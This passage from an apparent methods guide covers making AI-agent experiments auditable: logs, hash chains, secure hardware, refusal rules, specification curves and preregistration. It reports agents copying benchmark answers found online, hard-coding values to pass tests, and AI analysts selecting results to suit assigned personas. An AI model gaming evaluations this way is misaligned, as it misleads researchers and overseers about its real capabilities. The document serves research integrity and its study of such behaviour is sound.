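- every tool call, with its arguments and its result
- every error and retry, and any text that the software removed or summarised to shorten the history
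- with several agents, which one acted and which messages it had received
- the reason the run ended, the final answer and the grader's output

Crashed and abandoned runs need logs too. If agents crash more often after seeing the high figure, comparing only the completed runs is no longer fair.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found in its logs

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard around one shared program, which handled all 21,730 runs. To add a scaffold, a developer only has to supply a function that takes a task and returns an answer. The program runs each task in its own environment, can use hundreds of virtual machines at once, and stores every model call under the task's identifier. Most scores come from a single run per task because repeating the runs was too expensive.

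Nobody could read that many logs. The team used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches logs for behaviour that a written rule describes, on 1,634 of them from three benchmarks. It found that:

- in eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answer online instead of working it out
- some agents wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass the tests
- in roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file
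- one benchmark told agents to leave the answer blank if they couldn't find the information, while the scaffold told them to answer and mark the attempt as unsuccessful, so some models' explanations for not answering counted as wrong answers

With only a table of scores, readers would have credited the agents that copied an answer and mistaken a browser crash for a failure of the model. Scores also don't distinguish between kinds of failure. In the airline tasks, one agent bought a ticket with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment, but it gets the same score as if it had done nothing.

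The flags from the automated reading were fairly accurate. The team checked three samples of 31 to 49 flagged logs by hand and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. The team didn't measure how many cases the tool missed, so there may have been more shortcuts. The logs also don't prove that the obstacles caused the failures. To test that, researchers would have to restore the run to the point of failure, remove the obstacle and let the agent continue, which the team couldn't afford.

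Logs are also hard to interpret without a record of the scaffold. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) works through a quality check on 40 hacking challenges. Before interpreting the logs, it describes the task, the environment and what the agents knew, and notes that they were not explicitly told they were being evaluated.

### Shared formats for logs and results

If every laboratory stores its logs differently, an auditor has to write new software for each study. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) addresses this. *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, from Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, describes it as a standard for recording user messages, agents' responses, tool calls and the environment's replies. Others have adopted the format too. Transluce's *Harbor* guide explains how to load ATIF files into Docent, and the Go project has published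 code for reading them.

NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* page documents software that writes one file for each top-level agent, with any agents it started nested inside. The page's sample configuration sets the model name to "unknown", so a file can evidently follow the format and still leave out something as basic as which model the agent used.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) offers a common format for evaluation results, with an optional file for individual answers and tool calls. Its software converts the output of three widely used evaluation programs, HELM, Inspect AI and lm-eval-harness, into this format. By May 2026, its public collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

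The format accepts incomplete records because a stricter one would have excluded most existing results. On average across the 31 data sources, only 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% gave the platform that ran the model. A shared format makes these gaps visible but can't supply the missing information. The format also only partly supports experiments with several interacting agents.

The collection has already helped explain failed reproductions. The team reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the official HELM records. On one benchmark, the two sets of results covered different questions because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. On another, one model's official answers were empty and had scored zero, while the new ones contained text. The team could not have found these causes from the overall scores alone.

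### Checking that a log is unaltered and complete

An auditor who receives a log from the researchers has to consider that someone may have edited it. A hash chain makes edits detectable. The software stores a hash with every entry and computes it from the entry and the previous hash:

h_t = H(h_(t−1), e_t)

Here e_t is entry number t, h_t is its hash and H is the hash function. Changing entry 12 changes its hash and every later one. But the owner of the log could recompute the whole chain, so someone else has to hold the final hash. A time-stamping service can sign the hash together with the date, without seeing the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes the result as proof of existence and integrity, meaning that the log existed on that date and hasn't changed since. The time stamp doesn't show whether the entries were true when the researchers wrote them.

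Proving that the logs are complete is harder. The pricing team could run its experiment ten times and hash only the logs from runs that gave an index of 0.30. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with external timestamps, explicitly excludes this problem from its goals. Its system protects only the events that reach the recorder.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes a program called K-Veritas. Researchers start their experiment through the program, which records the code, the printed output and the computer's activity. It sends a hash of this record to an outside service, which signs it with a key that the researchers never hold. The service also registers every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, so the signed record shows how many runs there were. For agents, K-Veritas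 logs each designated action before letting it take effect, so the agent can't take such an action without leaving an entry.

Researchers could still do their unsuccessful runs outside K-Veritas, and someone who controls the operating system could feed it false readings. Keita and Homan acknowledge both gaps and argue that the program at least makes fraud more laborious. That argument is weaker for agents built on commercial models. K-Veritas can flag a faked training run because the graphics processor was idle, but when the model runs on the provider's computers, the researchers' machine does little work even in an honest experiment. An auditor might learn more by comparing the token counts in the logs with the provider's bill.

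Independent reruns test whether the logged behaviour really occurs, which no signature can do. If an open-weight model runs in a fully deterministic set-up, the auditor can repeat randomly chosen runs and compare them word for word. Suppose someone has altered 5% of the logs. The chance that a sample of 60 contains at least one altered log is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

With a commercial model, a rerun won't exactly match even a genuine log, so the auditor can only compare distributions. This comparison could expose a fabricated index of 0.30 if the true value were near zero, but it wouldn't reveal a handful of altered prices.

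### Running the experiment in secure hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested a method that doesn't rely on the researchers' honesty. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and shuts out even the computer's owner. The procedure has four steps:

1. The secure hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, so that both parties can check it.
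2. The model's owner and the auditor each send in their material encrypted. Neither sees the other's.
3. The hardware runs the auditor's test on the model.
4. It publishes the result in a signed statement, together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

The prototype ran a small Llama model on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. It worked, but it was slow and expensive. The hardware couldn't use a graphics processor and needed a compressed version of the model. This version answered 51.4% of the questions on a knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on ordinary hardware. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which matches the cost on ordinary processors without the secure environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics processors to reduce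 the overhead to about fivefold.

Everyone involved still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The method also needs the model's weights inside the secure environment, so researchers can't use it with a commercial model unless the provider cooperates. The three benchmarks involved single prompts, whereas an agent that searches the web takes in outside text. The hardware can certify that this text arrived but not that it was genuine.

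### What researchers may be unable to share

Logs can contain personal data, such as a customer's messages or files that an agent opened. Someone may later have a legal right to have that data erased, which conflicts with keeping a record that nobody can change. *NovaFabric* (2026) discusses ways to remove text from a sealed record while keeping the rest verifiable. The simplest approach is to hash each message separately, with a random string added to prevent anyone from guessing the message from its hash. The researchers can then delete a message and leave its hash in place. An auditor can see where a message is missing but can no longer check what it was.

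Providers of commercial models often return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or nothing at all, so the researchers never have the full text. The log should record that the provider withheld the reasoning, along with the number of reasoning tokens, because an empty field could also mean that the model didn't reason. An auditor can still see what the agent did, but has less evidence about why it did so.

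Researchers can rarely justify discarding text to save storage. At about four characters per token, the 2.5 billion tokens in the leaderboard's logs would take up roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Much of an agent's log is repeated text, because the scaffold resends the history at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs add up to 1,275,000 tokens, but only 50,000 of them are new. Software can store each message once and refer to it by its hash. Screenshots, videos and copies of the environment take up far more space, so researchers may be able to keep them for only a sample of runs.

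Published logs can also spoil a benchmark, because they contain its questions and often the answers. These could end up in future training data, and agents with web access can find them during the test. Scale Labs calls the second problem search-time contamination and reports that agents often acknowledged in their logs that they had found the test questions on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard therefore encrypts its logs and publishes a script for decrypting them, which keeps the text from web scrapers but lets any reader open it. An agent that can download files and run commands could in principle decrypt the logs too, so the most sensitive ones may have to stay with vetted auditors until the benchmark is retired.

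## Analysis decisions and how far they can move a result

A complete log of the pricing experiment records everything the agents wrote, but the researchers still have to calculate the index of 0.30 from it. They have to turn the text into prices, decide which runs to include and summarise those runs. Two teams could make different choices at these steps and report different findings from the same log without either making a mistake.

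### The decisions between an answer and a finding

| Decision | Options in the pricing experiment | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Take the first number in the answer, the last, or the one after "Price:" | The code, and the share of answers it couldn't read |
| Refusals | Exclude them, retry, or keep any number the agent mentions | The rule, what counts as a refusal, and the count in each condition |
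| Malformed answers | Treat "1,000 to 1,200" as 1,000, as 1,100 or as missing | The rule, with examples |
| Exclusions | Drop prices above 5,000, or keep everything | The threshold, when the researchers chose it, and how many runs it removed |
| Outcome measure | The anchoring index, or the share of agents that copy the figure | Every measure the researchers calculated |
| Aggregation | Medians or means, over all runs or for each item first | The order of the steps |
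| Statistical test | A test of medians or of means | The test, what counts as one observation, and the number of tests |
| LLM judge | A second model decides whether an answer is a refusal | The judge's snapshot, prompt and settings, and how often it agrees with human readers |

Published papers often leave these decisions out. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reviewed 28 simulations with LLM agents to see whether a stranger could rebuild the main model call from the paper and its linked materials. For 85% of the papers, a stranger would have to guess the retry policy, and 93% didn't report how often answers were unreadable. These percentages are approximate because one person assessed all the papers.

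A parsing error can go unnoticed for a long time. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) describes a parser that stored a rating for only 15.6% of 67,340 GPT-5 replies. The team corrected the data only after using the resulting figures to develop hypotheses for a preregistered follow-up. It could correct the data because it had saved every raw reply.

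A few refusals can remove a lot of data if the analysis requires nearly complete sets of answers. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a Llama model refused 37 of 1,500 questionnaire items (2.5%). The analysis kept a personality profile only if at least 14 of the 16 answers for every trait were valid, and this rule removed five of the 15 profiles.

Refusals also depend on the settings. With a manual reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 480 of Huang's trials about veterinary dilemmas. With reasoning off or set to low, it refused almost all of them. Dropping only the refusals would have compared the settings on different questions, so Huang left these dilemmas out of the main analysis and reported them separately.

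### Two refusal rules for the pricing experiment

Suppose the pricing team ran 11 agents for each suggested figure. Some agents declined to set a price but still mentioned one, as in "I can't value this without seeing it, but perhaps 450."

| Suggested figure | Clear prices | Prices mentioned after declining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 480, 550, 590, 620, 650, 700, 780 | 400, 450, 500, 500 |
| 200 | 260, 300, 330, 350, 380, 400, 420, 450, 500 | 400, 450 |

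If the team excludes every agent that declined, the medians are 620 and 380, and the index is 0.30. If it keeps the prices they mentioned, the medians become 550 and 400:

anchoring index = (550 − 400) / 800 ≈ 0.19

Both rules are defensible. The study of cultural norms excluded such numbers because a model that declines a question and then offers an estimate has answered a different question. But the agents that hedged may be the ones the figure influenced least. Four of them received the high figure and only two received the low one, so excluding them could exaggerate the effect.

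Researchers can also replace refusals with a typical answer. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals in its main analysis and checks the effect of replacing them with the most common answer to the question. In the pricing experiment, filling the gaps with each condition's median would keep the index at 0.30, but the dataset would appear to have 22 prices when only 16 are real, and it would understate how much prices vary.

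Using means instead of medians gives four possible results:

| | Medians | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude agents that declined | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| Keep the prices they mentioned | 0.188 | 0.225 |

The refusal rule affects the result far more here than the type of average does. Whether the team can claim that the agents anchor as much as people do also depends on this rule, since the typical human range starts at 0.3. The paper should report the number of refusals for each figure and the result under both rules.

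### Why cheap reruns invite a search

Researchers also make such choices before they reach the analysis. A specification is one complete combination of design and analysis choices. Vaccaro's taxonomy lists 31 choices that researchers make when they set a specification or report it.

| Group | Choices |
|---|---|
| Agent selection | Model family, version, parameters, inference budget, fine-tuned or base model |
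| Scaffolding and environment | Memory, tools and sandbox, placement of instructions, number and roles of agents, timing and batching of requests |
| Prompt engineering | Wording, worked examples, length of context, retrieved documents, order of instructions |
| Experimental design | Tasks, stimuli, number of samples per condition |
| Response processing | Parsing and coding, refusals, validity criteria, retries |
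| Analysis pipeline | Outcome variable, aggregation, statistical test, covariates, multiple comparisons, outliers |
| Reporting | Selective reporting, presenting exploratory results as planned, undisclosed pilot studies |

Vaccaro starts from the fact that many of these choices have no obviously correct default and can change the result. Since each new attempt with agents costs so little, researchers can keep adjusting the experiment until it gives the result they expected, perhaps believing they are just fixing a bad prompt. This is a specification search, and the resulting paper will usually show only the final version of the experiment.

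A simple calculation shows the danger. If an effect doesn't exist, a test at the usual 5% threshold still finds one in 5% of experiments. The chance that at least one of 20 independent experiments finds it is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Reanalysing the same data 20 times would carry a smaller risk because the results would tend to agree. But each new prompt or model produces new data, so searching across agent experiments is closer to running independent tests.

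When analysis choices change the estimated effect, more runs don't solve the problem. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents each analysed the same question about trading volume. Every estimate was statistically significant, but some were positive and others negative, depending on how the agent had measured volume. A larger sample would have made the estimates more precise without resolving this disagreement.

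Researchers who delegate the analysis to an agent should also record every analysis it tried. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with personas that favoured opposite conclusions tried different analyses and selected results that suited their persona. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that actively searching through specifications shifted conclusions far more than differences in prior beliefs did, and it recommends disclosing the exact prompts.

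No list of choices is likely to be complete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues tried to sort 1,120 decisions by AI analysts into a fixed taxonomy, and about a third didn't fit. Vaccaro's argument concerns opportunity and incentive, and doesn't establish how many researchers actually search this way.

### 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment

To show how much room there is for such a search, Vaccaro measured anchoring under every combination of six choices:

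- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive or none)
- three distances between the suggested figure and a plausible answer (high, medium or low)
- three ways of delivering the figure (comparative, embedded or incidental)
- five estimation questions
- two outlier rules (include or exclude)

This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. Their indices range from below 0 to above 1, so a paper could conclude that models anchor like people, don't anchor at all, or anchor in the opposite direction, depending on which specifications it reported.

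Testing several models doesn't necessarily show that a result is robust. Vaccaro imagines a paper that reports consistent anchoring across three models from different families. There are 84 ways to pick three models out of nine, and the researchers may have picked the three that agreed.

The full range shouldn't be attributed to arbitrary choices alone. Anchoring may really be stronger for some questions than others, or for more distant figures, and those differences would themselves be findings. Only the outlier rule is purely a matter of analysis. Random variation between runs also widens the range. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether models anchor. The demonstration also doesn't show how much damage a poor analysis rule does by itself.

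### One survey simulated in 252 ways

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examined how well silicon samples match real people under different configurations. The first study used data from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measured belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve. The other compared gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. The two scores correlated at 0.26.

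Cummins had models answer both scales as each of the 85 people and varied four things:

- the model (nine in total)
- the temperature (0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5) or, for four reasoning models, the reasoning effort (low or high)
- the personal details in the prompt (none, age and gender, or an extensive profile)
- whether the model saw all the questions together, one scale at a time or one question at a time

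The five models with a temperature setting had 20 combinations of model and setting, and the four reasoning models had eight. Multiplying these 28 by three levels of detail and three ways of asking gives 252 configurations.

The correlation between the scales ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher who ran only one configuration could have reported a strong positive relationship, a moderate negative one or none. The average was 0.21, close to the human value. The closest single result, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 with extensive details and one question at a time. Changing only the temperature moved the correlation to −0.18 at 1.5 and to 0.00 at 0.5.

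Cummins also checked whether each silicon sample ranked the 85 people correctly and reproduced the spread of their answers. The rankings were poor, with correlations of at most 0.40 for one scale and 0.22 for the other. No configuration was best on every measure. Those that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at recovering the relationship between the scales. Researchers therefore can't justify using a configuration for one purpose by showing that it did well on a measure of something else.

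Cummins excluded a simulated person if any of their answers was invalid, and a configuration if fewer than half of its simulated people had complete answers. Some configurations gave everyone the same score, so no correlation could be calculated for them. That left 232 of the 252 configurations in the reported range of correlations, −0.40 to 0.78. Cummins points out that refusals and malformed answers are part of how a configuration performs, so the results describe only the usable output.

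### A published result under 66 configurations

The second study re-examined a well-known 2023 demonstration by Argyle and colleagues. They took real respondents to a 2016 American election survey and had GPT-3 predict one answer at a time from a person's other answers. They then measured how strongly each pair of variables was related and compared these relationships with those in the human data. The correlation between the two sets was 0.72, which suggested that the model had captured much of how Americans' characteristics and opinions are related.

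Cummins repeated the procedure with the first 500 complete respondents. The 66 configurations combined four newer models, their temperature or reasoning effort, three prompt styles and two amounts of background information. Thirteen configurations couldn't produce a result for every variable because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. Among the other 53, agreement with the human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

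The top of that range also depends on how many complete simulated respondents a configuration needs to be included. Cummins kept configurations with as few as six. Among those with at least 100, the highest value was 0.78 and the lowest was still 0.23, so the configuration that scored 0.84 must have lost more than 400 of its 500 respondents to unusable answers. When Cummins removed gender, age and race from the analysis, all 66 configurations produced a result, and the range widened to between 0.01 and 0.86.

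Cummins recalculated the 0.72 from the original GPT-3 output and got the same value. But it describes only one model with one prompt, and someone who had started with another reasonable configuration might have concluded that the method works badly.

### Whether people vary just as much

The first study's sample of 85 people is small, and another 85 people wouldn't have given exactly 0.26 either. Cummins measured this variation by splitting the human data in half 1,000 times and using one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for predictions from the silicon samples, so the silicon samples were almost as good as a fresh group of about 42 people.

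Cummins replies that the best configurations in this comparison undermine the idea of a silicon sample. The best one beat the human half in 89% of the splits, but its prompt contained no personal details. The prompts of the top seven included at most age and gender, so they can't have succeeded by simulating particular people. Random sampling adds little variation at temperature 0, yet results from the 31 usable configurations at that setting ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

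The size of that spread supports the reply. For 85 people and a true correlation of 0.26, the standard error is approximately

(1 − 0.26²) / √84 ≈ 0.10

The standard deviation across the temperature-0 configurations was 0.37, over three times as large. The comparison is rough because some of these configurations gave nearly everyone the same answers, which makes correlations unstable. The objection does show that the human benchmark was too imprecise to identify a good configuration, but the differences between configurations would remain even if researchers recruited thousands of people.

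Cummins warns against assuming that these results apply to simulations in which agents act and interact. Both studies used survey questions and personas, and agent simulations involve different choices.

### Simulations with several agents

The closest equivalent for interacting agents is a study by Downes and colleagues, who rebuilt a published naming game. In each round, paired agents each choose one of two letters, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Eventually the whole group of 24 settles on one letter. The team identified six choices that anyone rebuilding the game must make, and ran a baseline and seven variations 20 times each.

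Six of the variations made little difference. The share of groups that settled on the letter M was 35% in the baseline and 30% to 55% in these variations, a difference that chance could explain with only 20 runs. One variation changed how the software handled unreadable answers and again gave exactly 35%. Fewer than 1% of answers were unreadable, so the rule rarely applied. When a paper reports a failure rate this low, readers can infer that this decision probably doesn't matter.

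In the seventh variation, the prompt addressed the model as a player instead of an outside observer. All 20 groups then settled on M, three times as fast. The original paper states that the model is an observer, so this variation shows what happens if a reader misses that instruction. Downes and colleagues used a different model from the original. They also changed only one choice at a time, so their experiment can't detect effects that depend on a combination of choices.

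Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) also found uneven effects in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Presenting the same persona as a bullet list instead of a paragraph reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2. The largest gap between persona formats was similar with Claude Haiku 4.5 but only about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game had little effect.

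The same team simulated a social network of 100 agents to study echo chambers, varying which agents had the most connections. When opponents of AI regulation had the most, 69% of interactions were between agents with the same opinion, compared with 76% when supporters did. A second common measure, the similarity in opinion between connected agents, showed no significant difference. A paper could therefore reach a different conclusion about whether well-connected agents affect echo chambers depending on which measure it reported.

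These experiments confirm that some choices can completely change a multi-agent result. But they covered far fewer combinations than Vaccaro or Cummins did, so they don't support a general estimate of how sensitive such simulations are to such choices.

### When models label the data

Researchers also use models to label text, such as marking whether a sentence in a party manifesto is left-wing, and then run statistics on the labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels gave. Their measure of risk is

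risk = (false effects + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

The rate of false effects is measured on hypotheses where human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates are measured on the rest. Dividing the sum by two gives the two kinds of hypothesis equal weight. For GPT-4o, the rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, so the risk was about 31%. For the smallest models it was about 50%, close to the 53% for labels chosen at random.

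Deliberately searching for a wrong result succeeded even more often. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction.

These rates partly reflect a strict significance threshold. If human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, the result counts as a miss even though the estimates are nearly identical. Errors were most common near the threshold, but they also occurred far from it. GPT-4o was the best model in the comparison, and current models may do better.

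In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalysed one study under 960 specifications. The original study had used a model to find language about warmth and community in statements by German politicians, and found more of it in left-leaning parties. Most of the 960 results pointed the same way, but when the team sampled an equal number of sentences from each party, most estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero.

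The two studies are compatible, because a finding can point in the same direction under most specifications while a determined researcher can still find one where it does not. Linde and colleagues also found that unlabelled sentences were unevenly distributed across parties, and one model failed on more than half of the sentences. Dropping these failures could bias the result, just as unequal refusals could in the pricing experiment.

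### Specification curves

Researchers can report many specifications at once with a specification curve. The upper part of the plot shows the result of every specification, usually sorted from lowest to highest. Marks in the lower part show which choices produced each result.

With the four results from the pricing experiment, the upper part would show 0.188, 0.225, 0.300 and 0.310. In the lower part, the two lowest results would have a mark beside "keep the prices they mentioned", and the two highest beside "exclude agents that declined". The marks for medians and means would alternate. A reader could see that the result depends mainly on the refusal rule. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) interprets a much larger curve in the same way. With one value for the length of a time period, no combination of the other choices confirmed more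 than six of the original study's 12 hypotheses.

A specification curve can mislead if its specifications are badly chosen, and Linde and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Many poor specifications can make a sound finding look fragile, a criticism that another researcher made of an analysis with 3.6 billion combinations. A fragile finding can also look solid if the curve includes thousands of nearly identical specifications. Researchers should therefore justify each option they include and explain what they left out.

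Researchers should also separate interchangeable choices from choices that change the question. Two reasonable ways of reading a price from the same answer belong on one curve. Pricing a chair and pricing a car may deserve separate curves, because a difference between them could be a finding about anchoring. Ye and colleagues make a similar distinction. If a result changes with a meaningful condition, researchers should narrow the claim to the conditions where it holds, whereas a result that changes with the format of a prompt depends on the implementation.

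A small budget is a weaker excuse for not varying analysis choices than for not varying design choices. Applying another refusal rule to saved answers takes seconds, whereas trying another prompt or model requires new runs. A team with little money might therefore vary only the few design choices most likely to matter.

### Calibration and confirmation

Sometimes researchers need a single configuration, for example to simulate a large survey. For these cases, Cummins recommends dividing the human data into a calibration part and a confirmation part. Researchers compare configurations on the calibration part, choose the best by a criterion they set in advance, and test only that one on the confirmation part. This guards against choosing a configuration that matched the data by luck.

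Cummins tried this with both studies:

| | Calibration half | Confirmation half |
|---|---|---|
| First study: correlation in the silicon sample | 0.169 | −0.02 |
| First study: correlation among people | 0.165 | 0.357 |
| Second study: agreement between silicon sample and people | 0.877 | 0.804 |

In the first study, the chosen configuration matched the human correlation almost perfectly in one half of the data, then missed it by about 0.38 in the other. The human correlation more than doubled between the halves, so the target was not stable. Cummins thinks the smaller sample probably explains why the first study did worse, but doesn't rule out other causes. The second study's result is encouraging, although it comes from the configuration that lost most of its simulated respondents in the main analysis. If the same rule for complete answers applied here, each half contained fewer than 50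 usable simulated respondents on average.

The pricing team could use a similar split without any human data. It could develop its parser, refusal rule and prompt on half of the items for sale, then leave them unchanged and calculate the index on the other half. New runs on the original items would be a weaker check, because they would show whether the team had been lucky with its runs but not whether it had tuned its choices to those items.

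## Registering the design before the data

The pricing team got an index of 0.30 when it excluded agents that declined to set a price, and 0.19 when it kept the prices those agents mentioned. If its paper states the exclusion rule and links to the code and every log, an auditor can confirm that the team applied the rule, but can't tell whether it chose the rule before the experiment or after seeing both results. An auditor can tell which choices were fixed in advance only if the team committed to them in a dated record before the data existed.

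Researchers preregister a study by posting their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan in a public registry that records the date, before they collect the data. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials. Psychologists took up the practice after a replication crisis. In one large project from 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Vaccaro argues that researchers who experiment on AI agents should preregister too, and offers a template.

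### Vaccaro's template, filled in for the pricing experiment

Many of the template's fields belong in any good record, such as the exact model and the full prompts. Others only make sense in a plan, or are easy to leave out once the results are in. The entries on the right are invented.

| Field | What researchers register | Entry for the pricing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, access dates, sampling settings, and limits on tokens, time and retries | `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` through the API, 3 to 9 June 2026; low reasoning effort; 2,000-token limit; two retries after a failed call, none after a refusal |
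| Prompts | Every message, word for word | System message, user template, 40 items for sale and both suggested figures |
| Pilot history | Number of prompt versions, models tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses | 12 wordings on two models, tested on five other items; indices from 0.05 to 0.55; the team kept the wording with the fewest refusals |
| Confirmatory analysis | Main outcome, statistical test, decision rule and exclusions | 50 runs per figure for each item; average index across items with a 95% interval; agents that decline are excluded |
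| Exploratory analysis | Analyses that may suggest new hypotheses | Whether agents mention the suggested figure in their explanations |
| Robustness set | Every variant the team will try, with a promise to report them all | Three models, four prompts and two refusal rules, giving 24 results |
| Staged decisions | Rules for changing the design after seeing early data | If over 10% of the first 200 answers reach the token limit, double it, discard those answers and start again |
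| Sharing | Where others will find the raw outputs, data and code | Public repository with all logs |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun | No agent has priced any of the 40 items |

Much of the value of registering a design comes from the decision rule, which limits what a team can claim after seeing the data. The pricing team could commit to claiming that agents anchor only if the whole interval lies above 0, and that they anchor about as much as people do only if the whole interval lies between 0.3 and 0.6. With an index of 0.30 and an interval from 0.26 to 0.34, the team could make the first claim but not the second. Without the rule, it could have made the second claim by pointing out that 0.30 is within the human range.

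The robustness set prevents a team from reporting only the models that agree. Staged decisions allow legitimate adjustments. In Vaccaro's example, the plan adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to harder questions if it is above 90%. Researchers can also depart from the plan later if they say so and explain why.

### A preregistered study of coding agents

Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, tested whether agents use more tokens when they review and fix messy code. Four agents reviewed each of 465 proposed code changes, and a fifth made the fixes. The team repeated this with three models and compared the token counts with CodeHealth, a code quality score from 1 to 10.

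The team registered its hypothesis word for word, along with hashes of all the prompts. To count as a success, better code had to be associated with lower token use for all three models, and the 95% confidence interval had to exclude zero for at least two of them. If the direction was right but fewer than two intervals excluded zero, the team would make no confirmatory claim. The results met the standard, with each extra point of CodeHealth associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. The association disappeared when the team adjusted for file size. The paper labels this analysis exploratory, so readers know the team had not planned it as a test.

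The attestation may need more than a yes or no. The team registered the study on 20 August 2026, after the review agents had started but before the fix agent ran, so a statement that data collection had not begun would have been false. The exploratory analyses also traced the association to the review stage, which was already under way when the study was registered, so the registration date can't rule out that early data influenced the plan. The paper discloses this sequence. A more useful attestation would list which data already exist and who has looked at them.

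### The argument and the objections to it

Vaccaro's argument can be broken into five premises, each of which faces an objection.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Agent experiments involve many defensible choices that can change the result | Any single registered specification is therefore arbitrary |
| Cheap reruns tempt researchers to search through those choices, so they need a constraint | Registration can't constrain anyone when an experiment costs a dollar |
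| A finished paper doesn't reveal the search | Open code lets readers test the alternatives themselves |
| A public plan made in advance prevents the search or reveals it | Researchers can search in secret and register afterwards |
| The benefits outweigh the costs | Fixed plans discourage unexpected discoveries |

### When an experiment costs a dollar

Horton (2023) raises the objection about cost in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, which gave GPT-3 several classic problems from behavioural economics for about $50 in total. Horton argues that a registry works for ordinary experiments because each one has a fixed cost, but that the benefit is hard to see "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". A researcher can run a one-dollar experiment in secret, register it and run it again, which would be hard to afford for a psychology study with 500 paid participants.

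Vaccaro replies that low costs make registration more necessary because they make searching easier. This shows that the field needs a safeguard, but it doesn't answer Horton's doubt that registration would work. Vaccaro also points out that researchers widely endorse PROSPERO, a registry for systematic reviews, even though reanalysing existing papers is also cheap. But their endorsement doesn't show that registration has made the reviews more reliable.

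The objection is weaker for expensive experiments. The 21,730 runs behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Few teams could afford to rehearse a study of that size in secret, so Horton's reasoning supports registering it. The objection remains strong for experiments that consist of a prompt and an answer, including the simplest form of the pricing experiment.

### Registering after a secret pilot

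Vaccaro accepts that researchers could explore widely and then register only the version that worked. The template asks for the pilot history, and Vaccaro argues that a public record makes lying riskier. This will help honest researchers who would not otherwise think to mention discarded prompts, but it will do little to stop a determined cheat, because nobody else can see pilots that were left out.

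Testing on new items can offer more protection. Suppose agents don't anchor at all, and a team secretly tries prompts until one produces a significant effect by luck. If the team registers that prompt and tests it on new items, the chance of another false positive is back to the usual 5%. The pricing team could even register a rule for choosing items instead of a list, such as the first 40 chairs that a named auction house offers after the registration date, so that nobody could have tried prompts on them beforehand.

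Testing on new items protects only against chance results. If one wording really does make agents anchor and nineteen others don't, the effect will also appear on the new items. The registered result would be true of that one prompt, but a paper that presented it as a finding about agents in general would mislead its readers, who would need the pilot history to notice.

### One specification out of thousands

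Even a team that ran no undisclosed pilots registers only one of many reasonable designs. Vaccaro proposes registering a set of models, prompts and settings, together with a rule for combining the results. The rule might be to report a specification curve, a pooled estimate or the worst result in the set.

This works if the team can afford it. The pricing team's robustness set has 12 combinations of model and prompt (the two refusal rules need no extra runs), and each needs 4,000 runs (40 items × 2 figures × 50 runs). All 48,000 runs would cost $480 at one cent each, or about $88,000 at the leaderboard's average of $1.84. A team that can pay for only one specification can still register it, but should limit its claim to that specification.

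### Reproducible and credible results

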